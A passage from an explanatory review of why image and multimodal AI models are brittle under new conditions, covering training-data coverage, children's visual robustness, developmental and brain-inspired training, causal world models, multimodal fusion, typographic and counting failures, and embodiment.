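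Close matches therefore explain only a small part of CLIP's lead. But deleting the sketches most like a test picture of a dog leaves many sketches of other animals. For *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024), Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues removed the whole style. They labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand as photographs, renditions (such as drawings, paintings and cartoons) or unclear, and trained a classifier to sort the rest. At least 6.4% of the images left after the 2023 experiment's deletions were renditions. They then trained CLIP models on datasets of equal size, with and without renditions, and cleaned the test sets in the same way.

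| 57 million training images | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Random web images | 37.0% | 39.6% |
| Photographs, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |

Models trained without renditions lost more than half their accuracy on them, while their accuracy on photographs held up. The proportional loss was the same with 4 million training images as with 57 million, so more photographs did not make up for the missing renditions. Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect this to hold for larger collections, though they couldn't test it.

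The two experiments are compatible because CLIP can recognize a drawing without having trained on a close copy of it, as long as it has trained on other drawings. It may recognize a sketch of a dog by combining what it learned from photographs of dogs with what it learned from sketches of cats. The later experiment offers some support for this. Models that started with more photographs needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on renditions, so the photographs must have taught them something useful about drawings.

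The same question applies to newer models, but it is harder to answer because their training data are larger and often secret. Zhao warns that a model can look robust because a benchmark resembles its training data. The LAION-C distortions reduce this problem because they are very rare on the web, and the best models still outscored people on most of them. This is evidence against the strictest form of the coverage view, in which a model can handle only the styles it trained on. However, some of the models' success may have come from visible backgrounds.

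### Rare things need many examples

Even a vast collection covers most things thinly. Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, counted how often 4,029 concepts, such as kinds of object and activity, appeared in five collections of captioned images. They then compared the counts with the performance of 34 models. Accuracy rose in a straight line with the logarithm of the count:

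accuracy = a + b × log₁₀(number of examples)

Each equal gain in accuracy therefore required multiplying the number of examples by the same factor. For example, if b is 10 points and a model recognises a bird species 40% of the time after training on 100 pictures of it, reaching 50% would take 1,000 pictures and reaching 70% would take 100,000.

The pattern persisted when the researchers removed the 50 million training images most similar to the tests, and when they switched to artificial images with a different mix of concepts. The pattern still doesn't prove that rarity causes all the difficulty. A wormsnake is rare in web pictures, but it may also be harder to tell from its relatives than a zebra is.

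More than two thirds of the concepts hardly appeared. Adding another web collection might not fix this, because the same concepts tended to be rare in all the collections. Udandarao and colleagues gathered new pictures of 290 of the rarest, including eggnog and the tropical kingbird, and tested 40 CLIP models on them. Accuracy was up to 20 points lower than on ImageNet. The larger models were closing the gap, gaining about 1.6 points on the rare concepts for each extra point on ImageNet, so scale was still helping in 2024, at least with naming things in photographs.

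### Can any dataset cover the long tail?

Driving has the same problem, with higher stakes. Suppose there are a million kinds of strange situation on the road, and a car meets each kind once per billion miles on average. It would then meet one of them every 1,000 miles on average. Waymo's cars had driven 271 million miles by June 2026. After that distance, a fleet would still not have met about 76% of the kinds, and would meet a new one roughly every 1,300 miles. After ten times that distance, it would not have met about 7%, and would meet a new one roughly every 15,000 miles.

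The software may need to encounter a situation more than once to learn it. If it needed 1,000 examples of each, the fleet would have to drive about a trillion miles, some 3,700 times Waymo's total. Developers can reduce the mileage by simulating or staging rare events, but only events that somebody has thought of. Real driving presumably also includes situations much rarer than one in a billion miles.

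Training data coverage is the best-supported explanation of why some image models are more robust than others. Fang and colleagues found that the training images were almost the only thing they changed that affected robustness. But coverage can't fully explain robustness, because no finite dataset includes every situation, and some systems cope with situations they weren't trained on. Nor does it explain every failure. Waymo's trouble with school buses, for example, began with a software update.

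The better a learner reuses what it knows, the fewer rare situations its training data has to include. A system that must learn each situation separately needs training on every one, while a system that can recombine familiar parts needs training on far fewer. CLIP seems to do some of this recombining with animals and drawing styles. Hogan did it at his first traffic break, using what he already knew about patrol cars and flashing lights.

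## What makes people robust?

People cope with many conditions they have rarely or never encountered. The proposed explanations are years of visual experience, the order of that experience, the structure of the brain, an understanding of causes, and surroundings that people built to suit themselves. Researchers have given networks infant-like training and brain-like structures, with measurable gains. The support for causal understanding is mainly mathematical, and the support for the claims about evolution and the built world is mostly analogy.

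### Is it just experience?

If robustness simply accumulated with experience, young children should be much less robust than adults. Huber, Geirhos and Wichmann (2022) tested this in *The developmental trajectory of object recognition robustness* with 146 children aged 4 to 15, nine adults and five networks. The children saw each photograph for 300 milliseconds, then a noise pattern, and then pointed to one of 16 icons. Some saw photographs with salt-and-pepper noise, and others saw ones that looked smeared by rain.

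The youngest children, aged 4 to 6, named fewer objects than adults even in clear pictures, but distortion reduced both groups' accuracy by nearly the same proportion. Much of the gap on clear pictures came from particular categories. The children recognised 36% of the clear pictures of clocks, compared with 97% for adults, but did almost as well as adults on cars and airplanes. They also tended to fail on the same noisy pictures as adults. On noisy pictures, error consistency averaged 0.361 between people of different ages and 0.127 between people and networks. The children seemed to learn more categories as they grew up without becoming much more robust to distortion. Indiana University's *Learning from infant perspective* describes a similar result in toddlers, who recognised familiar objects from silhouettes about as well as from realistic images, though they did worse with blurred images.

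Huber and colleagues then estimated how many images a child has seen. A five-year-old has been awake for about 99 million seconds and has made about 254 million fixations, the brief pauses of the eyes on one spot. Most fixations show nearly the same thing as the one before, so the researchers counted one new image for every 3 to 24 fixations. That gives 10.6 to 84.8 million images.

| Network | Different training images | Total, counting repeats | Robustness |
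|---|---|---|---|
| ResNeXt | 1.3 million | 115 million | Below 4- to 6-year-olds |
| BiT-M | 14 million | 420 million | Similar to 6- to 7-year-olds |
| SWAG | 3.6 billion | 7.2 billion | Similar to 13- to 15-year-olds |

SWAG needed more than nine images for every fixation a 14-year-old has made. The researchers conclude that children's robustness is unlikely to come from accumulated exposure alone.

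The size of the children's advantage depends on how images are counted. BiT-M trained on 14 million different images, about as many as a six- or seven-year-old would have seen by the lower estimate, so by that count the network learned as efficiently as the child. The children have a clear advantage only if repeated images are counted too. The test also favoured people slightly, because the researchers used only photographs that at least two adults had recognised in earlier experiments.

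People may also add to their experience by recombining memories in imagination and dreams. Huber and colleagues cite a network that became more robust when its developers added dream-like phases to its training. Their estimate of people's experience leaves out imagination and dreams because it counts only what reaches the eyes.

Evolution is another possible source of robustness. Seeing well in snow or darkness helps an animal find food and avoid predators, so natural selection may have given people a head start, much as earlier training does for a network. People can't have inherited examples of bicycles or keyboards, which were among the test categories, so whatever they inherited must be more general, such as a tendency to learn objects by their shape. This explanation is plausible but hard to test, because Huber and colleagues tested nobody under four, and by that age the effects of inheritance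 and experience are hard to separate.

### Does it help to start with poor eyesight?

Newborns have blurry sight with little colour, and they can't detect faint contrasts. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) gave networks a similar start by altering the training pictures according to measurements of human sight from birth to age 25. In the main version, each pass through the training data represented two months of life.

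The software made three changes to each picture, which all weakened as the simulated child grew. It blurred the picture to match the sharpness of sight at the child's age. It mixed the picture with a grey copy to reduce the colour. It also split the picture into wave patterns, from broad to fine, and deleted those too weak for a child of that age to detect, to imitate poor contrast sensitivity. The researchers then tested every network on pictures without these changes.

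They trained ResNet-50 this way on 1.5 million photographs, then used the pictures with conflicting shapes and textures to measure how often it followed shape. With ordinary training, it followed shape 34% of the time. A version tuned for accuracy reached 70% and was also slightly better at recognising ordinary photographs, at 65% against 63%. A balanced version reached 83% but lost about four points of accuracy on ordinary photographs, and a version tuned for shape reached 90%. Children aged 4 to 6 scored 88% in Huber and colleagues' experiment.

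The balanced version was also more accurate on damaged pictures. When the damage was severe, it was about twice as accurate as the ordinary network under noise, blur and bad weather, and three to four times as accurate when image quality was poor, for example after heavy compression. Under the strongest version of one standard adversarial attack, its accuracy was 39%, compared with 11% for the ordinary network.

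The network outperformed much larger models on a test that hides simple shapes in the layout of a natural scene, so that a viewer has to take in the whole picture to find them. The shape-tuned version, trained on ImageNet's 1.28 million photographs, named 36% of the shapes. Gemini 2.0 Flash named 21%, GPT-4o 15% and Llama 4 Scout 12%. Those were general-purpose models from 2024 and early 2025, so the result is weak evidence about the leading models of late 2026. But it shows that a small network can learn something that larger ones had not learned from much more data.

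Part of the improvement may come from training on similar damage, since a network trained on blurred pictures should handle blur better. The researchers checked this by applying the changes separately. Blur and colour changes helped mainly with blurred and compressed pictures and did little against noise or weather, as expected if this explanation is right. The contrast change helped with most kinds of damage, including noise, which was not one of the three changes. It also had the largest effect on how often the network followed shape. A network trained with the contrast change alone did so 73% of the time, compared with 41% for blur alone.

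When Lu and colleagues shuffled the same range of changes in time, the network followed shape less often, so the order mattered too. This comparison measured only the use of shape, and the resistance to damage might still come from the altered pictures, whatever their order.

In *Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes*, Cai, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained networks without labels on videos of objects, which went from blurred to sharp and from grey to colour as training progressed. They also trained the networks to represent neighbouring frames similarly, since objects don't change identity from one moment to the next. These networks became more robust to corruptions. Networks that spent the first 30% of training in this infant-like stage and the rest in standard training outperformed those with standard training throughout, on both familiar and unfamiliar kinds of images.

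Evidence from people is less direct. Some babies are born with cataracts, which cloud the lens of the eye. Lu and colleagues note that after surgery these children can have lasting trouble recognising how the parts of an object fit together, perhaps because they missed the normal early stage of blurry vision. But they also missed months of useful sight, which could cause the same trouble.

### Copying parts of the brain

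Some researchers change the network instead of its training. In *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness* (NeurIPS 2020), they put a fixed model of the primary visual cortex, the first area of the cortex to process signals from the eyes, in front of an ordinary convolutional network. The combination outperformed the ordinary network by 18% on a benchmark that mixed adversarial attacks with common corruptions. Most of that gain probably came from better resistance to the attacks, since the conference's reviewers called the network only "marginally more robust to image distortions".

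Piper, Oliveira and Marques (2024), in *Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness*, added the earlier stages of sight as well. Their model of the retina compares each point with its surroundings and corrects for local brightness and contrast, so a general darkening or fading of the picture changes the output less. They tested it on small corrupted photographs:

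| Added to the network | Relative gain in accuracy on corrupted pictures |
|---|---|
| Visual cortex | 10% |
| Retina | 13% |
| Both | 18% |

These gains are relative, so if the ordinary network labelled 25% of the corrupted pictures correctly, for example, an 18% gain would raise that to 29.5%. The full version also lost about 4% of its accuracy, in relative terms, on clear pictures. Early visual processing therefore seems to help, but this version of it closes only a small part of the gap.

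The brain also has many recurrent connections, which feed the results of later processing back to earlier stages. Standard image networks process a picture in one pass, whereas a recurrent network can go over it several times. *Recurrent Connections Aid Occluded Object Recognition by Discounting Occluders* (Ernst, Triesch and Burwick, 2019) compared the two on partly hidden digits, using networks of matched size. The recurrent networks did significantly better. With each pass, their internal description of a partly hidden digit tended to move closer to that of the same digit in full view.

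People may do something similar. According to *Going in circles is the way forward* (2020), a review of this research, flashing a meaningless image just after a partly hidden object makes the object harder to recognise, both for people and for a recurrent network. The flash presumably interrupts the later passes. But the review points out that a one-pass network with more layers can reproduce any fixed number of passes. Recurrence may therefore save connections without letting a network do anything a one-pass network can't.

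A larger test gives only limited evidence that recurrence makes a network more robust. In *Deep Feedback Models*, Calhas and Oliveira (2025) compared a network with feedback to the same design without it, using ImageNet pictures shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels. With no noise, the feedback network was right 41.8% of the time and the other 36.3%. At the highest noise level, the figures were 27.8% and 26.0%. Calhas and Oliveira call the feedback network more robust because it was more accurate at every noise level, but it lost 14 points to noise while the other lost 10. They also added the noise during training, so the test didn't measure how either network handles an unfamiliar kind of picture.

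### Understanding causes

Huber and colleagues also suggest that people learn efficiently because they have intuitive theories of how objects and other people behave. They trace this idea partly to Lake and colleagues' 2017 paper, *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*. Someone who understands that dim light changes how a cup looks, but not what it is, can apply that to a shoe. Intuitive theories of people may explain how Hogan dealt with his first traffic break.

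The flu example from the first section shows why causal knowledge can help. Flu causes coughing, so a causal model would store how common flu is and how often people cough with and without it. When the flu rate rises from 5% to 30%, only that number changes. A model that instead stored how common coughing is and how likely flu is with and without a cough would have to change all three numbers. The coughing rate would rise from 14% to 34%, the chance of flu with a cough from 32% to 79%, and the chance of flu without a cough from 0.6% to 4.5%. *An Analysis of the Adaptation Speed of Causal Models* (2020) compared the two kinds of model mathematically and found that the causal one adapts much faster when the change affects the cause.

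Richens and Everitt (2024) proved in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that to cope with a wide enough set of shifts, an agent must have learned a causal model of its environment, however its developers trained it. By "agent" they mean anything that makes choices in pursuit of a goal, such as a doctor or a program.

To see how the proof works, suppose 30% of patients have an illness, and 80% of patients with a certain substance in their blood are ill. The substance might cause the illness, or the illness might produce the substance. A doctor has to give everyone on a ward the same diagnosis, "ill" or "not ill", and wants to be right as often as possible. She can't examine the patients, but she knows somebody has injected a share q of them with the substance and given the rest a perfect cure.

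If the substance causes the illness, 80% of the injected patients will be ill, so the share of ill patients on the ward is 0.8 × q. A good doctor switches her diagnosis to "ill" when this share passes one half, at q = 62.5%. If the illness produces the substance, the injections make nobody ill. The share is then 0.3 × q, which never reaches one half, so she never switches. An observer who knew only her diagnosis at each value of q could therefore tell which causes which and, if she switched, calculate the 80% as 0.5 / 0.625. Richens and Everitt use such switching points to reconstruct every cause, direct or indirect, that affects how well the agent does.

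The theorem makes three main assumptions:

- The agent's choice doesn't alter the facts that determine whether it was right. A diagnosis, for example, doesn't change who is ill.
- The best choice depends on the conditions, so the agent can't succeed by always giving the same answer.
- The agent copes with every shift that directly resets or alters any of the variables in its environment, and with every random mixture of such shifts.

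If the agent always makes the best choice, its choices reveal the causal model exactly, except in rare, finely balanced cases. If its choices are slightly worse, they reveal an approximate model, which may lack the weakest causal links. Richens and Everitt also proved the converse, that an accurate causal model is enough for an agent to choose well after any such shift.

Later work relaxed some of the assumptions. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, extended the theorem to agents whose actions change their environment, such as a factory robot. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, required good performance only on average. In his setting, an agent bets on how often an action will have a certain result in n attempts, then makes the attempts. If it loses on average 5% of the best achievable chance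 of success, its bets reveal the true probabilities to within about 9 percentage points on average when n is 10,000, but only about 25 when n is 100. With a single attempt, the agent can do well without an accurate model.

The theorem doesn't show how an agent could learn a causal model. In the blood example, hospital records of which patients had the substance and which were ill would fit both causal stories equally well. More records of the same kind wouldn't help tell the stories apart, but injecting a few people with the substance would. Richens and Everitt make the same point about training. Rewarding a system for robustness gives it an incentive to learn causes, but it can't learn causes that can't be inferred from its data.

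Training sometimes produces a usable model of the world, though. Richens and Everitt cite a network that learned only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. It formed an internal record of the board, and when researchers altered that record, its predictions changed to match, even for boards unlike any in its training. Bhatia's puzzle model, by contrast, failed on boards that were almost solved. Nayebi's analysis fits that failure, since no theorem can guarantee that an agent will learn distinctions its tasks never test.

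The theorem is also limited as evidence about people, because it applies to agents that cope with every possible shift, and nobody does. People are more like an agent that copes with only some shifts. Richens and Everitt expect such an agent to have learned part of the causal model, but the theorem doesn't prove this, and it doesn't show that people recognise a dog in fog by reasoning about causes.

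### A world built for people

People may also seem robust because they built much of the world in which they are compared with AI systems. Traffic cones are bright so that drivers notice them, and road signs have letters large enough to read at speed. An officer's raised hand works because drivers know what people mean by it. A driver who copes with an unfamiliar construction zone therefore has help from the people who designed it for human drivers. Waymo's cars have to use the same signals. Barcodes, in contrast, are designed for machines, and a cheap scanner reads them reliably although almost nobody can read one by eye.

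Image tests can favour people in a similar way, because photographers usually frame a picture so that a person can tell what it shows, and people decide which label is correct. The best models beat the average person on the LAION-C distortions, which nobody designed to be easy for people. That result fits this explanation, although the models may have used the background.

The argument applies best to roads, tools and signs. It can't explain why people handled blur and noise better than the networks of 2018, since nobody designed blur or noise to suit human eyes. It also remains largely an analogy. A direct test would add machine-readable markers to some construction zones but not others, then count how often driverless cars entered each kind. If the markers removed most of the errors, much of the gap between people and driverless cars in those zones would come from how the zones are marked.

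## Does combining vision, language and other inputs reduce brittleness?

A second kind of input can supply information missing from the first, as when a driver in thick fog hears a car before seeing it. Multimodal models, which take in more than one kind of input, such as images and text, might be less brittle for the same reason. Experiments on people show what this benefit depends on. Current models often don't benefit, and an extra input sometimes makes them perform worse.

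### How people combine sight and touch

People who can both see and feel an object rely more on whichever sense is more reliable at the time. *The effect of active hand movement on visually perceived depth direction* describes the best-known experiment, which Ernst and Banks published in 2002. People judged the size of objects by sight and touch while the researchers added visual noise. As the noise increased, people relied less on sight and more on touch.

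*Visual-haptic integration with pliers and tongs* gives the rule that people roughly follow. Each sense produces an estimate with a typical error, σ (its standard deviation), and gets a weight in proportion to 1 / σ²:

weight of sight = (1 / σₛ²) / (1 / σₛ² + 1 / σₜ²)

Here σₛ is the typical error of sight and σₜ is that of touch. The weight on touch is 1 minus the weight on sight. Suppose sight is typically off by 1 mm and touch by 2 mm. Then 1 / σ² is 1 for sight and 0.25 for touch, so the weights are 0.8 and 0.2. If an object looks 50 mm wide and feels 55 mm wide, the combined estimate is 51 mm. Its typical error is √(1 / 1.25), or about 0.89 mm. Adding touch makes the estimate more accurate than sight alone, even though touch is the less accurate sense.

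People don't follow the rule exactly. Kirsch and Kunde (2019), in *Multisensory integration in virtual interactions with distant objects*, asked people to enclose objects on a screen with cursors they moved by hand. Their judgements changed in the direction the rule predicts, but not by the predicted amounts.

### Two conditions for a gain

*The Subjective Visual Vertical and the Subjective Haptic Vertical* points out that the two senses must make unrelated errors. In the example, if the errors had a correlation of 0.5, the weights of 0.8 and 0.2 would give a typical error of 1.06 mm, slightly worse than sight alone, and the best weight for touch would be zero.

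The system must also know which input is unreliable at the moment. Suppose the view becomes blurred and the typical error of sight rises from 1 mm to 4 mm:

| Situation | Weight of sight | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Clear view, sight alone | 1 | 1 mm |
| Clear view, both senses | 0.8 | 0.89 mm |
| Blurred view, touch alone | 0 | 2 mm |
| Blurred view, both senses, new weights | 0.2 | 1.79 mm |
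| Blurred view, both senses, old weights | 0.8 | 3.22 mm |

If someone's sight became less reliable and they kept giving it the same weight, they would do better to close their eyes. People usually adjust, but they can fail to when nothing warns them that their sight is unreliable. *Effects of Haptic Information on the Perception of Dynamic 3-D Movement* describes a classic experiment in which a lens changed how large an object looked. People who held the object while looking at it mostly trusted their eyes. In another experiment, people relied less on sight when stained glass blurred their view.

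### Language as a training aid

Language can also help during training, even if the finished model receives only pictures. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (October 2026) tested two ways of using it. In explicit guidance, a language model turns a written description of each class into numbers, and training encourages the image network to represent classes similarly if their descriptions are similar. In implicit guidance, the image network's output passes through part of a language model before the final classification. The researchers trained small networks on TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, and tested them on sets of images whose distribution differed from that of the training data.

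| Test images | No guidance | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (TinyImageNet) | 58.7% | 65.6% | 60.0% |
| Outliers (ImageNet-O) | 41.7% | 46.7% | 42.2% |
| Artistic renditions (ImageNet-R) | 10.6% | 15.0% | 12.1% |
| Pictures selected to be hard for classifiers (ImageNet-A) | 1.9% | 2.9% | 2.4% |

These gains may not conflict with Fang and colleagues' finding that captions added little to CLIP's robustness, because they measured effective robustness, which excludes gains that come with better ordinary accuracy. Explicit guidance raised accuracy by 6.9 points on ordinary pictures and by 1 to 5 points on the shifted ones. The guidance study didn't fit a baseline relating the two, so the shifted gains may be no larger than ordinary accuracy would predict.

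The amount of data also differed. Explicit guidance raised accuracy from 79.6% to 84.8% with a fifth of CIFAR-10's training pictures, but it added only 0.3 points with the full set. Descriptions may partly make up for missing pictures, which would matter less for models trained on millions of images.

The tests of shortcuts give better evidence that guidance changes which cues a network uses. On bird pictures with misleading backgrounds, accuracy on waterbirds over land rose from 12.5% to 18.2% with explicit guidance and 20.2% with implicit guidance, so the guided networks still got about four in five of these pictures wrong. In another test, most of the women in the training photographs were blonde and most of the men were not. Accuracy on women who weren't blonde rose from 28% to 48% with explicit guidance and 54% with implicit guidance.

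Gupta, Sundaram and colleagues (2025), in *Better Together*, proved for a simplified linear model that text can teach an image model something that more images can't, if the text contains information the images lack. For example, a model could learn from one sentence that a robin has a red breast, but not from any number of black-and-white photographs. The text doesn't have to be a caption for any particular picture.

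### Several inputs under new conditions

MMDG-Bench, a benchmark from May 2026, is the broadest test of whether multimodal systems cope with new conditions. In *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained 7,402 networks to compare eight specialised methods with a plain baseline. The baseline pools all the training data and minimises the average error. The specialised methods add steps meant to help with new conditions, such as stopping one input from dominating the others.

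Earlier studies had used different data and training procedures, so their results were hard to compare. Dong and colleagues gave every method the same data splits, starting networks, training budget and number of tuning attempts. They chose the settings without using any data from the new conditions, and repeated the final training with three random seeds.

The benchmark covers four kinds of shift:

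- **Surroundings:** recognising actions filmed by a camera on the cook, in a new kitchen.
- **Style:** recognising actions such as running when humans, animals or cartoon characters perform them, with one of the three groups left out of training.
- **Operating conditions:** diagnosing motor faults from vibration and sound at a new speed.
- **Culture and language:** judging the feeling a speaker expresses, from video, sound and words, in recordings from another culture or in another language.

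The table compares the baseline with the best specialised method for each shift, and with a network trained on data from the new conditions. The first two rows are for video and sound.

| Shift | Baseline | Best specialised method | Trained on the new conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surroundings | 59.8% | 64.9% | 71.1% |
| Style | 68.9% | 71.0% | 92.8% |
| Operating conditions | 69.9% | 78.2% | 99.9% |
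| Culture and language | 65.6% | 66.6% | 75.2% |

Dong and colleagues call the gains marginal. That is fair for style, where the gain is about the size of the variation between random seeds, but less so for the motors, where the best method gained more than 8 points. The larger problem is that a method's gains on one shift or network may not carry over to another. The best method for new kitchens did slightly worse than the baseline on motors. Another method, MOOSA, beat the baseline on all four shifts, but fell below it on both kitchens and style when the researchers switched to newer networks for processing video and sound.

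More varied training data helped more than any method. Training the baseline on two kitchens instead of one raised its accuracy by 8.5 points, and training on three motor speeds instead of one raised it by 27. The larger training sets also contained more examples, so variety may not account for the whole gain.

Adding a third input, optical flow, had mixed results. Optical flow records how each part of the picture moves from one frame to the next. Adding it lowered the baseline's accuracy on the style test from 68.9% to 67.9%, but it helped several methods in new kitchens. Software calculates optical flow from the video itself, so a fault in the video is likely to affect both inputs, which breaks the condition that the inputs make unrelated errors.

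### Missing and corrupted inputs

A model can fall back on a second input only if that input carries enough information by itself. On the style test, the baseline's accuracy fell from 68.9% to 67.1% without sound and to 28.5% without video. Better fusion (the step that combines the inputs) probably couldn't have prevented much of the loss without video, because a stronger audio network trained on sound alone also scored 28.5%. Randomly removing one input during training raised accuracy on sound alone to 32.7% and barely reduced accuracy when both inputs were present.

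In other cases, the system did worse because it kept using an input that had become misleading. When networks trained on animals and cartoons were tested on humans, removing the sound raised the baseline's accuracy from 75.9% to 78.9%. When networks trained on one set of English recordings were tested on Chinese ones, removing the words raised accuracy for eight of the nine methods and left the ninth unchanged. A person who knew no Chinese would ignore the words and go by the face and voice.

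Methods also differed in which input they depended on. In one motor test, removing the sound raised one method's accuracy from 56% to 68% but lowered another's from 63% to 16%, about the same as guessing. The second method had the best score with both inputs, so an ordinary test would have ranked it first.

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Majorization-Guided Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language Models under Modality-Specific Shift*, examine why a damaged input can take over. Their system scores each possible label separately from the image and the text, then combines the scores:

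combined lead = a × image's lead + (1 − a) × text's lead

Suppose a system combines scores from text and an image, using weights that add up to 1. The text puts the right label ahead of a wrong one by 2, and the image puts it behind by 3. The system then chooses the wrong label if the image's weight is more than 2 / (2 + 3), or 0.4. If damage to the image makes it more confidently wrong, with the right label behind by 8, any image weight above 0.2 is enough. High confidence can therefore give a bad input more influence over the answer.

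Chen and colleagues try to detect this without knowing the right answers. Their method checks whether each input's pattern of confidence has changed from its recent average and whether the two inputs disagree, then adjusts the weight given to each input. When the text had shifted, this raised accuracy on ImageNet from 58.0% to 66.5%. When both inputs had shifted, it raised accuracy only from 21.7% to 26.3%, because changing the weights can't restore information that both inputs have lost.

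### When written words override the picture

A model such as CLIP can label a cup a dog if a note with the word "dog" on it is stuck to the cup. *SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2025) collected 1,162 photographs with misleading words in them and found that the words significantly reduced the accuracy of many models. Models that combined an image network with a larger language model were less vulnerable.

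The weighting rule for sight and touch doesn't fit this case well, because both senses measure the object's size, while the note doesn't measure anything about the cup. The model has to work out what the word refers to, and reading the word reliably makes the mistake more likely.

Telling the model what to ignore can help. *Language-Instructed Vision Embeddings for Controllable and Generalizable Perception* (2026) placed the name of a wrong class in the middle of ImageNet pictures and found that an instruction to ignore text made the image network more robust. But the same instruction would do harm if the model had to read a road sign. Researchers are still working on defences. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (November 2026) tests one on photographs with sticky notes and on pictures with words added as neon signs, billboards and watermarks.

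Newer models can also miss one of two messages in the same picture. In *Sorry Robot, Happy Human*, İncidelen, Kashkash and colleagues (2026) used a font that draws one text in thin, sharp lines over another in soft shading. Ten people read the shaded text correctly in 96% of 300 pictures. Six models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5, usually read the sharp text correctly but read the shaded text in at most 1% of pictures, even when the instructions explained where it was.

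When the researchers shrank the pictures until the sharp lines disappeared, the models read the shaded text at least 94% of the time. The models could therefore read the shaded text, but not while the sharp text was there. The font's designer made it to fool such models, so the result doesn't show how often ordinary documents cause this failure. None of the six models tested was its developer's strongest.

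### Familiar objects with something changed

A model's general knowledge can also override what a picture shows. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025) tested five leading models of the time on altered pictures of familiar things, such as an Adidas logo with a fourth stripe or a bird with three legs. The models answered every question about the unaltered pictures correctly, but averaged only 17% accuracy on counting questions about the altered ones. About three quarters of their answers would have been correct for the normal version. Removing the background raised accuracy by 21 points, while writing the subject's name on the picture lowered it by 2 to 6 points.

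*CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) ran a larger test on 16 newer models, using 554 pairs of pictures. One picture in each pair was normal, and the other showed something altered, such as a car with six wheels. Most of the counts were small, so that failures would be unlikely to come from trouble with counting itself.

| | Normal pictures | Altered pictures |
|---|---|---|
| People | 98.9% | 97.5% |
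| Average of 16 models | 91.6% | 49.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9% | 47.5% |

In 77% of their errors on altered pictures, the models gave the usual number. They were especially likely to do this when a part was missing, for example answering "four" for the legs of a three-legged dog. Replacing "parrot" with "animal" in the question made almost no difference, so recognising the parrot in the picture was enough to trigger the usual answer.

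The comparison favours people somewhat. Each human answer was the majority vote of 25 people who had passed a qualifying test that included altered pictures. The models also had to answer without reasoning first. But warning the models that some pictures were altered raised their average only to 53.8%, and reasoning added about 4 points for the four models tested with it.

Relying on expectations is often sensible. *Predictive Processing in Sport and Exercise Science* reviews evidence that people weigh what they expect against what they see, much as they weigh sight against touch. Suppose one dog picture in 10,000 shows five legs, and the visual evidence a model gets from a picture is 1,000 times as likely if the dog has five legs as if it has four. The odds are still about ten to one that the dog has four legs. If a warning gives the model reason to expect five-legged dogs as often as four-legged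 ones, the same evidence makes five legs almost certain. A model that weighed expectations and visual evidence properly would therefore change many of its answers after a warning, but these models changed few.

*Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) found the same problem in GPT-5, whose counting accuracy fell from 93% on original pictures to 15% on altered ones. On industrial pictures, however, GPT-5 did better on the altered versions (85%) than on the originals (73%). These tests leave out the strongest models of late 2026, which may do better.

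### When is another input worth adding?

An extra input is worth adding if it corrects more mistakes than it causes. Suppose a model that uses only pictures gets 80 of 100 right. Adding sound corrects 8 of its 20 mistakes but spoils 3 of its right answers, so the score rises to 85. In a noisy factory, sound might correct only 2 mistakes and spoil 10 right answers, lowering the score to 72. The developers would see the gain in their tests but wouldn't discover the loss until the system was in use.

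Combining inputs is most likely to reduce brittleness when they cover each other's blind spots. For example, a camera on a robot's wrist can see what the arm hides from the main camera. More inputs don't help if the fault lies in what the system does with them. Waymo's cars carry several types of sensor, and the car on the flooded road had already detected the water.

Broader training can also reduce brittleness more than adding a second input does. On MMDG-Bench's style test, a version of CLIP that used only pictures scored 91%, compared with 71% for the best method that used video and sound. The web images CLIP was trained on probably included plenty of animals and cartoons. But CLIP scored only 33% on the kitchen videos, where the baseline with video and sound scored 60%.

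Developers can check for a harmful input by removing each input in turn and testing the system under new conditions. If accuracy rises, as it did when Dong and colleagues removed the words from the Chinese recordings, the system is relying on something it should ignore. This test requires labelled examples from the new conditions. A fault that comes and goes, such as fog on a camera, needs a system that can adjust while running.

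## Does having a body and acting in the world reduce brittleness?

According to the embodiment hypothesis, intelligence develops through a body's activity in the world, as each movement changes what the senses take in. If this is right, a robot that has handled cups should cope with an unfamiliar kitchen better than a model that has only processed pictures of kitchens.

Supporters of the hypothesis make three claims that need separate evidence. One is that acting yields better training data, because a learner that moves sees each object from many angles. Another is that acting lets a system get information it lacks, for example by looking behind a box. The strongest is that a physical body gives an understanding that nothing else can.

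In *The Development of Embodied Cognition: Six Lessons from Babies* (2005), Linda Smith and Michael Gasser based their case for embodiment on how babies learn, which is through several senses at once and by exploring, which lets them create their own lessons. Around 1990, the roboticist Rodney Brooks had argued that a robot should keep checking the world instead of relying on a stored model of it, since the world is always up to date. He also held that a system can't be intelligent unless its internal representations are grounded in the physical world, which comes close to saying that intelligence requires a body.

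Experiments give some support to the claims about training data and missing evidence, while the strongest claim remains largely untested.

### The same task in a grid and in a room

Hill, Lampinen and colleagues (2019), in *Environmental Drivers of Systematicity and Generalisation in a Situated Agent*, trained a small network by trial and error to follow instructions such as "put the picture frame on the bed". In one version, the network moved a marker around a flat nine-by-nine grid seen from above. In the other, it moved through a simulated 3D room with a first-person view. In both, it practised lifting ten objects but putting only three of them on the bed. The researchers then told it to put the other seven there, which required combining familiar parts in a new way.

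| Environment and view | Trained combinations | Untrained combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Grid, fixed view from above | 99% | 40% |
| Grid, view centred on the agent | 93% | 60% |
| 3D room, first-person view | 99% | 63% |

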